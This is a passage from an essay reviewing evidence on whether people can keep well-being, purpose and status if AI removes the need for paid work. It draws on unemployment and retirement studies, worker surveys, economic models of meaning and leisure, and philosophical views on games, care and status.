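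Government jobs are another substitute. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. In Arab countries, public employees are happier than private-sector employees, but they have also had better pay, more security and lighter workloads, so the comparison is weak evidence about government work itself. Many young people in the Gulf preferred to stay unemployed until a public job came up. When oil prices collapsed in 2014 and governments tried to move citizens into private companies, few were prepared for the lower pay or had the skills. Results from the American Civilian Conservation Corps of the 1930s are more encouraging. Taking part added about a year to young men's lives and 4.6 percent to their lifetime earnings.

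The best evidence that other people's expectations matter comes from Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. Their life satisfaction rose significantly when they became pensioners, although their income hardly changed and they gained no structure, company or activity. They were, however, no longer expected to have a job. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age. Winkelmann and Winkelmann similarly found that men over 50 who left the labour force were no less satisfied than when they had jobs, while men aged 30 to 49 who left lost about three quarters as much satisfaction as if they had been unemployed.

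Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short of what people need, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that money does not replace everything a job provides. They left out the guaranteed-income trials, which are the most direct test of how people live on such payments. The American retirees also show that people can live satisfying lives with a secure income and no job.

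### What workers say they would do

Jacobs commissioned a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, who were asked how much money they would need to stop working. He classified workers by their main motivation: the work itself for 33 percent, pay and benefits for 26 percent, the company of others for 23 percent, and recognition for 17 percent. These proportions were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers.

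Jacobs then asked what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would lead people to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary. For them the textbook view holds on balance, because the job's burdens outweigh whatever they enjoy about it. But 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary to leave. They value the job itself, after allowing for its burdens, at more than a fifth of their pay. This group made up 21 percent of low earners and 22 percent of high earners, so it is not limited to people in glamorous careers.

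People's stated motives made surprisingly little difference to their answers. The median worker who values the work itself would leave for 80 percent of salary, compared with 70 percent for the median worker motivated by pay. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other differences, Jacobs found an average gap of only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for those who refused every offer.

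Answering a hypothetical question has no consequences, and people may predict badly how they would feel after a year without work. They may also doubt that a guaranteed income would last, or fear that they could never get their job back. Lottery winners, who face a real decision, are much more likely to stay in their jobs. Part of the difference is that winners keep the prize whether or not they work, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to choose between the job and the payment. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. The company has an interest in how people think about automation, although the results do not obviously favour it.

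In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 70 percent of American workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. More of them, 81 percent, said this about their role in the family, which is also where the refugees' standing improved most.

### Income, happiness and meaning

A richer society might make up for some of these losses. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reviews data on income and wellbeing from many countries. Richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people in the same country, and average satisfaction is higher in richer countries. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so 10 percent more income is associated with about the same gain for a rich household as for a poor one. The gains don't stop at any clear level of income.

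This pattern makes the distribution of income important. Suppose a government takes 10,000 dollars from a household with 200,000 dollars and gives it to one with 20,000:

Gain: ln(30,000 / 20,000) = 0.41

Loss: ln(200,000 / 190,000) = 0.05

If the pattern reflects cause and effect, the poorer household gains about eight times as much satisfaction as the richer one loses. AI could therefore make people considerably happier if everyone shared in the income. But other changes can cancel the benefit. The share of Americans who say they are "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s, even though the country has become richer. Stevenson points to loneliness as one likely reason.

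In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose. The difference disappeared once researchers accounted for religion. The Japanese government asks people how strongly they feel *ikigai*, a word for whatever makes life worth living. People with higher incomes report slightly more of it, but volunteering and community involvement matter much more. Stevenson concludes that money does little for meaning by itself, so we cannot rely on higher incomes to replace the purpose people now find in their jobs.

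Stevenson sees a precedent in the machines that transformed housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the hard labour, but standards of cleanliness rose, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Much of it no longer felt necessary, and in 1963 Betty Friedan described the resulting discontent as "the problem that has no name". Stevenson concludes that people can build new identities when technology makes their old tasks less important, and that societies should give more honour to parents, neighbours, mentors and volunteers. However, many of the women found their new role in paid work. Women's labour force participation rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. People who lose their jobs to AI might not be able to find a new role in the same way.

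### From one lost job to a society with few jobs

Most of this evidence comes from people without jobs in societies where nearly everyone else works or is expected to. If part of the harm comes from not meeting that expectation, that part should shrink as more people stop working. Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment hurt people less when their partner, other adults in the household or many people in their region were also unemployed. Even in those regions most people had work, so the study is only weak evidence of what would happen if few did.

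Marienthal is closer to that situation, and its people became apathetic even though most of their neighbours were unemployed too. They were also very poor, and the rest of the country still expected them to work. The village is evidence that shared unemployment is not enough to prevent the damage, but it is not evidence of how people with good incomes would have lived there.

Retirees have comparatively good incomes, but they are a poor guide to how young people who had never worked would fare, because most retirees can look back on a career. In Winkelmann and Winkelmann's study, unemployed men under 30 suffered the most and those over 50 the least. Lottery winners are also a poor guide, because they can go back to work if they get bored.

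The transition could be harder on people than what comes after it. If AI took over office work years before physical work, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, the old expectations about work would still apply to people who had lost their jobs. Workers who kept their jobs might suffer too, since high unemployment around them can make them feel insecure and keep them in jobs they dislike.

Expectations about work might eventually change, and people could get more of their recognition from volunteering, caring for others or taking part in local life. But older volunteers benefit most when they feel appreciated, and nobody has yet studied whether they would still feel appreciated if a machine could give the same help better.

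## Whether people can have a purpose when their work is not needed

The argument that people would lose their purpose if machines did all the necessary work has three premises: people need to feel useful to others, most people now get that feeling from paid work, and nothing else could provide it as well.

Restrepo ends his paper on AGI with a version of this argument. He writes that work gave people the sense that others would miss them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy "we would not be missed".

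In Restrepo's account, human work would still have value. In the earlier example of his model, 100 workers keep producing as much as before while compute grows. If half of them stopped, the economy would lose 25 percent of its output at the start but only 0.5 percent once it had 99 times as much compute. Restrepo also thinks that hospitality and live performance could keep offering people "familiar and meaningful work".

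### Being useful and being needed

People can therefore be useful without being necessary, and it is not obvious which of the two they care about. Hardly any individual is necessary to an economy even now. If a nurse resigns, national output barely changes, but the people on her ward notice. They might not miss her if a machine could take her next shift. For the refugees in Bangladesh, work most improved how valuable they felt to their families, who would presumably miss them in an AGI economy too.

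Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, doubts that people need to serve any larger purpose. She argues that most people in history did not look for dignity or meaning in work, but that people do need a place in society and the respect of their peers. The finding that unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached pension age supports her view, since they had not become any more useful. But some of the workers she quotes do mention usefulness. A bartender who lost a job in Las Vegas during the pandemic told a reporter, "We want to feel useful." Respect and usefulness are hard to separate in a society where people respect each other largely for being useful.

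### How a job can lose its meaning

Joshua Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models jobs in which workers value both producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. A machine that could credibly do the job weakens the second of these, even if the employer keeps the worker.

Suppose a translator would want 60,000 dollars a year for a job that meant nothing to her. She accepts less because she values doing useful work at 6,000 dollars and knowing that the work depends on her at 10,000. A developer then shows the public a machine that translates as well as she does.

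| Dollars a year | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pay she would want for a meaningless job | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Value to her of doing useful work | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Value to her of knowing it depends on her | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pay needed to keep her | 44,000 | 54,000 |
| Cost of running the machine | 48,000 | 48,000 |

Before the demonstration, the developer cannot sell the machine at a profit, because the translator costs her company only 44,000 dollars. Afterwards the company must pay 54,000 to keep her, so the developer can charge almost that much for the machine and make a profit of nearly 6,000 a year.

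The company now pays nearly 10,000 dollars more for the same translations. Together, the company and the developer are 4,000 dollars worse off, because the machine uses 48,000 dollars' worth of resources to do what the translator would have done for 44,000. Gans calls the harm a "meaning externality". The developer does not pay for the harm and even profits from it, because it creates demand for the machine.

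A better translation machine produces better translations, which may be worth the loss of meaning in translators' work. Publicising the machine without improving it reminds translators that they are replaceable but doesn't make the translations better.

Wages make up for the loss if they adjust fully. In the example, this would happen if the translator could move to a job that still depended on her, because her company would then have to pay the extra 10,000 dollars to keep her. If changing jobs were difficult, the company might raise her pay by only 4,000, and she would bear the other 6,000 of the loss herself. The machine would then be no cheaper than employing her, so she might keep her job but enjoy it less.

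Full compensation seems unlikely if AI can do many jobs at once. Employers pay more for unpleasant work because workers can leave for other jobs. If every job open to the translator had also lost its meaning, her company would have little reason to pay her more.

The survey by Jacobs provides some evidence that the threat of automation reduces a job's meaning. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their job would leave it for a smaller guaranteed income than other workers would. The difference was two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. It was larger among people who valued the work itself or the company of others than among people motivated by pay, which is consistent with a loss of meaning. But the survey cannot establish cause, because workers who expect to lose their job anyway may also settle for a lower offer.

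### Whether paid work makes people feel useful

Adam Smith thought the division of labour could ruin the people who did the work. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he argued that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". Smith expected this to damage the man's conversation, his feelings and his judgment, both of his private duties and of his country's interests. As a remedy, Smith proposed basic schooling, partly at public expense. If he was right, work can be very useful to others and still make the worker's life worse.

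Repetition may do less harm than Smith feared. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper about why people build robots, cites Richard Sennett's work on craft, which found that routine can help people concentrate and develop skill. It also quotes Eric Hoffer, a philosopher and dockworker who in 1951 questioned the assumption that brilliant people cannot stand routine. Collier notes that the Chicago workers Studs Terkel interviewed in the early 1970s had mixed feelings about repetitive work. They hated having bosses who spied on them or talked down to them.

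The economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that about a quarter of workers in rich countries think their job may be pointless. Paid work therefore seems to make most people feel useful, but far from all.

A useful job can contain pointless tasks, so the questionnaire in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) covers individual tasks. It asks workers whether anything important would change if they stopped doing a task, and whether they do it only for the sake of bureaucracy or appearances. If AI took over only the pointless tasks, it would make jobs more meaningful.

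However, AI can also do work that people enjoy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how easily occupations could be automated with how satisfying and meaningful workers find them. In data from 2013, the jobs that were easiest to automate were less satisfying and less meaningful. That pattern had disappeared in data from 2023, which take language models into account. AI could now do part of the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives. Employers will not necessarily replace them, but AI may not remove the pointless jobs first.

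### Who should stop working first

If people get such different things from their jobs, it matters who gives up work first. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask what a planner would do who wanted the greatest total wellbeing and could decide everyone's work and income. The planner would give everyone the same income, because an extra dollar does most good for whoever has least. A person should then work only if:

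Output per hour + enjoyment of the work > value of an hour of free time

All three are measured in dollars. Suppose an hour of free time is worth 20 dollars to everyone, and machines then make society so rich that an extra dollar matters only a third as much. Free time and enjoyment are now each worth three times as many dollars.

| Worker | Output per hour | Enjoyment per hour at first | When free time is worth 20 dollars | When free time is worth 60 dollars |
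|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 15 dollars | 0 dollars | Stops | Stops |
| Carla | 15 dollars | 10 dollars | Works | Stops |
| Ana | 50 dollars | 0 dollars | Works | Stops |
| David | 5 dollars | 25 dollars | Works | Works |

The planner releases Ben first because he produces little and does not enjoy his job. He likes free time no more than Ana does, but society loses less output when he takes it. Korinek and Juelfs call this a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure. Ben ends up better off than Ana, since they have the same income and he has more free time. Many welfare systems do the opposite and make people with low productivity work for their benefits.

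David never stops working, because he enjoys an hour of work more than an hour of free time. He would go on even if he produced nothing. But if Gans is right, part of David's enjoyment may come from knowing that his work matters. A machine that could replace him might then reduce his enjoyment enough for him to stop as well.

Governments could not carry out this plan exactly, because they cannot observe how much people enjoy their work and because equal incomes would remove much of the reason to work hard. The result is more useful as an argument against forcing people into low-productivity jobs they dislike. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that such jobs are common, because a Gallup survey found that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide were not engaged at work. But people can be content without being engaged, and Collier cites Pew surveys in which about 85 percent of Americans were at least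 somewhat satisfied with their jobs.

The order of release could also hurt the people it is meant to help. Ben would be out of work while most of his neighbours still had jobs, and the evidence on unemployment suggests that this is when joblessness does the most damage. The planner could take account of such effects by subsidising work:

Subsidy = benefit to other people + benefit the worker fails to foresee

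A lonely man who turns down a job might have been happier with its routine and company, and his colleagues might have enjoyed working with him. Work can also have negative effects, as when people work long hours to outrank each other, and a social planner would then tax it. People disagree about how large the benefits of work are, so Korinek and Juelfs are wary of requiring people to work in order to receive an income.

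In the long run, they would prefer to find other sources of company, structure and meaning. They suggest humanity could think of itself as retiring after finishing its economic task, though people who never had a career might not see it that way.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people could then work about fifteen hours a week. He wanted to share out the remaining work instead of giving it to the most productive workers.

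Keynes was right about living standards. Output per person in the United States is roughly seven times what it was in 1929. But working hours have fallen much less than he expected. A full-time American working week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and at that pace it would have reached 25 by 2030, but it is still around 40. People spend more years in education and retirement than they did in 1930, but they have used higher productivity mainly to buy more.

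Keynes feared that a life without the need to work would leave humanity "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he took no encouragement from the rich people of his time, who already had plenty of leisure. He expected people to want some work for ages to come. In a passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, an online collection of writing about work, he suggested sharing the work as widely as possible in three-hour shifts, which he thought would satisfy most people.

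Later evidence fits the idea that people can benefit from only a few hours of work a week. The refugees' job took about seven and a half hours a week, and older volunteers benefited from a single hour. But sharing work equally would be expensive in jobs that require long training. If surgeons worked 15 hours a week instead of 40, a country would have to train nearly three times as many. Shorter shifts also wouldn't help people feel needed if machines could do the whole job.

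### Games, care and chosen projects

The philosopher John Danaher proposes games as a replacement for work. Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* summarises two problems from Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Automation can cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, which weakens their sense of achievement. It can also leave them fewer chances to contribute something of value to others or exercise their virtues.

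Danaher's case for games builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could get the ball into the hole faster by carrying it there, but that would not be golf. Since the obstacles were never necessary, a machine that can overcome them more easily does not make the game pointless. Players can still develop skill, work together and show courage or fairness.

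In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which technology also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. Nobody would need to jog if a pill kept them fit, and parents might know that a machine could bring up their child better. Bostrom thinks much would still be worthwhile, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities done for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals, take part in traditions and give each other reasons to act. For example, a bride might want her brother to give a speech at her wedding even if a machine could give a better one.

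Games replace the achievement in work better than they replace its usefulness, because winning at chess does not feed or heal anyone. Players do need each other, though, and a football team is weaker when one of its eleven players is missing. Care and friendship come closer to providing what Restrepo fears people would lose, because people often want a particular relative or friend and not just the help.

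Many workers say they would choose such activities. Jacobs asked people what they would do if they could no longer do their job but received a replacement income. Fifty-seven percent of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or care for others, as would 51 percent of those who valued the company of other people. Fifty-five percent of those motivated by status would start a business, look for another job or do something similar. But 79 percent of those motivated by pay would in effect retire and spend their time on leisure or travel. These are only intentions, and in the large American trial of guaranteed income, people spent most of their extra time on leisure.

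Marinescu thinks a person's attitude matters more than the activity. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care and enjoys music, trees and small acts of kindness. He would be harder to harm in the way Gans describes, since he values the cleaning itself. But the toilets need cleaning, and the film does not show whether he would be as content if a machine had already cleaned them. Marinescu also warns that wages give people a reason to work, but there may be no comparable incentive to find a worthwhile way to spend their time.

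### Status without work

Even if everyone had something worthwhile to do, they might not treat each other as equals. Collier looks at three groups whose members did not get their status from work.

Courtiers at Versailles under Louis XIV got land and positions through their connections. One of them, the duke of Saint-Simon, spent much of his life on disputes over rank, including whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. The music and theatre were splendid, but courtiers went to performances to see who else was there.

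The second group is the upper-class women of a Midwestern American city whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in the 1980s. Only one had a job. They all sat on the boards of institutions such as hospitals and the opera, where they mostly raised money. About a third disliked doing this but felt they had to. One said, "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". Many did not want the paid staff or the people they were helping to have too much influence.

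In the 1950s the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. Most of the men had insecure manual jobs, but their standing depended on a close circle of relatives and childhood friends. The community was warm, but it distrusted outsiders and demanded conformity. Boys might bully another boy who did too well at school.

Collier concludes that people whose dignity depends on belonging to a group start to control who can join and how members behave. Paid work gives adults another way to earn respect, through skills and contributions that strangers can recognise.

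Her examples show that leisure does not by itself make people equal, but none of these groups lived in a society where everyone had a secure income and nobody had to work. The courtiers had inherited a centuries-old system of ranks, as Collier acknowledges. Ostrander's women were defending a privileged position, and the West Enders relied on each other partly because they were poor. People with similar, secure incomes would have less to defend. Jobs also create differences in status, since a surgeon has more prestige than a cleaner.

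Games might provide some of the impersonal respect that Collier values in work. A chess club can rank its members by their results, whoever their parents are. Office jobs also allowed West Enders who wanted a different life to move to the suburbs, even if their old friends then stopped visiting. In a society without jobs, a secure income could pay for the move, but newcomers would need another way to earn the respect of strangers.
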